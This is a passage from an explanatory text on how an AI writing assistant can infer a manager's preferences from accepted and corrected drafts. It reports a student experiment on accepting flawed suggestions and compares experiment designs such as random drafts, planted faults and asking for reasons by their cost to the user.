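The last row divides the acceptance rate for sound suggestions by the rate for flawed ones. Writing reasons made acceptance better evidence of quality, because students accepted fewer flawed suggestions but not fewer sound ones. The small rise in acceptance of sound suggestions and the fall in students who accepted everything could both be due to chance.

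Requiring a separate decision on each suggestion made little difference by itself. In a third group of 62 students, who could accept all the suggestions at once, 32% did so, compared with 31% of students who had to decide on each one separately. An assistant that made the manager click "keep" beside every paragraph might therefore collect many more clicks but little more information about what the manager thinks.

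Even when students wrote down why they accepted a flawed suggestion, their reasons often had little substance. Vague approval, such as "worth adding" or "it's reasonable", was the most common kind of reason for three of the four flawed suggestions and tied for most common for the fourth, the irrelevant data source. It made up 10 of the 22 reasons that the researchers identified for accepting the irrelevant data source, and 15 of the 31 for accepting the illogical interpretation. Other students repeated the benefits described in the suggestion, especially for the flawed structure.

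Students also rejected bad suggestions for reasons unrelated to the intended flaw. Only 14 of those who rejected the made-up theory mentioned a factual error, while 24 said it contradicted their argument or was irrelevant to it. A system trained only on the rejections might treat all of these students as people who check references.

The experiment can't show whether writing reasons helped by making students think, by slowing them down or by hinting that something was wrong. Half of the suggestions were flawed, far more than a student would normally see, so the difference between the groups is more informative than the acceptance rates. Judging whether a suggestion is sound is also different from saying whether one likes it, and a manager who has to defend the paragraph order may just invent a reason.

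### What each experiment asks of the user

Every experiment takes some of the user's time or leads to some worse emails. In the greeting example, suppose the assistant sends one manager 100 formal and 100 informal drafts in random order. It can then estimate *a* to within about 13 percentage points, if *a* is the same in both directions. Compared with 200 formal drafts, the manager makes about 30 more corrections, which take three and a half minutes at seven seconds each. About 13 more emails go out with a greeting the manager didn't want.

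Writing reasons takes much longer. Among students who did not accept everything, the median time for the eight decisions was 297 seconds with reasons and 121 seconds without. The difference is about 22 seconds per decision, three times as long as it takes to correct a greeting. The extra time may be justified for a contract or a clinical note, but hardly for an email to Priya.

| Experiment | What the learner finds out | Main cost to the user | Main weakness |
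|---|---|---|---|
| Random drafts | How often the user follows the draft, and a range for what they prefer | More drafts they dislike | Can't separate tolerance from persuasion |
| Easier edits on some drafts | Which faults the user had put up with | Very little | May also draw attention to the fault |
| Planted faults | The correction probability for one kind of fault | Extra checking, and the risk of sending an error | Works only for faults the user is sure to dislike |
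| Questions about untouched passages | How often the user dislikes what they left alone | Interruptions | Answers may reflect the draft's influence |
| Decisions with reasons | Whether the user can defend a choice | A lot of time | Users may give empty reasons |

The best experiment depends on the kind of passage. Planted faults suit names, because everyone agrees on the right name, and using practice drafts keeps the risk low. Random drafts suit greetings, because either version will usually do. A one-click rewrite suits tone, because it is useful to the manager even if the learner discovers nothing. The manager rarely notices paragraph order, so showing two versions of an occasional email would probably reveal more about it than any experiment that relies on the manager to object. Reasons are best kept for claims that could do harm if wrong, such as the sentence about the budget limit.

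These measurements also go out of date. As the drafts improve, the manager may check them less, and an *a* of 0.7 measured in January could be 0.4 by June. Asking one question or introducing one random variation in every 50 emails would track that change and bother the manager less than a long test at the start.
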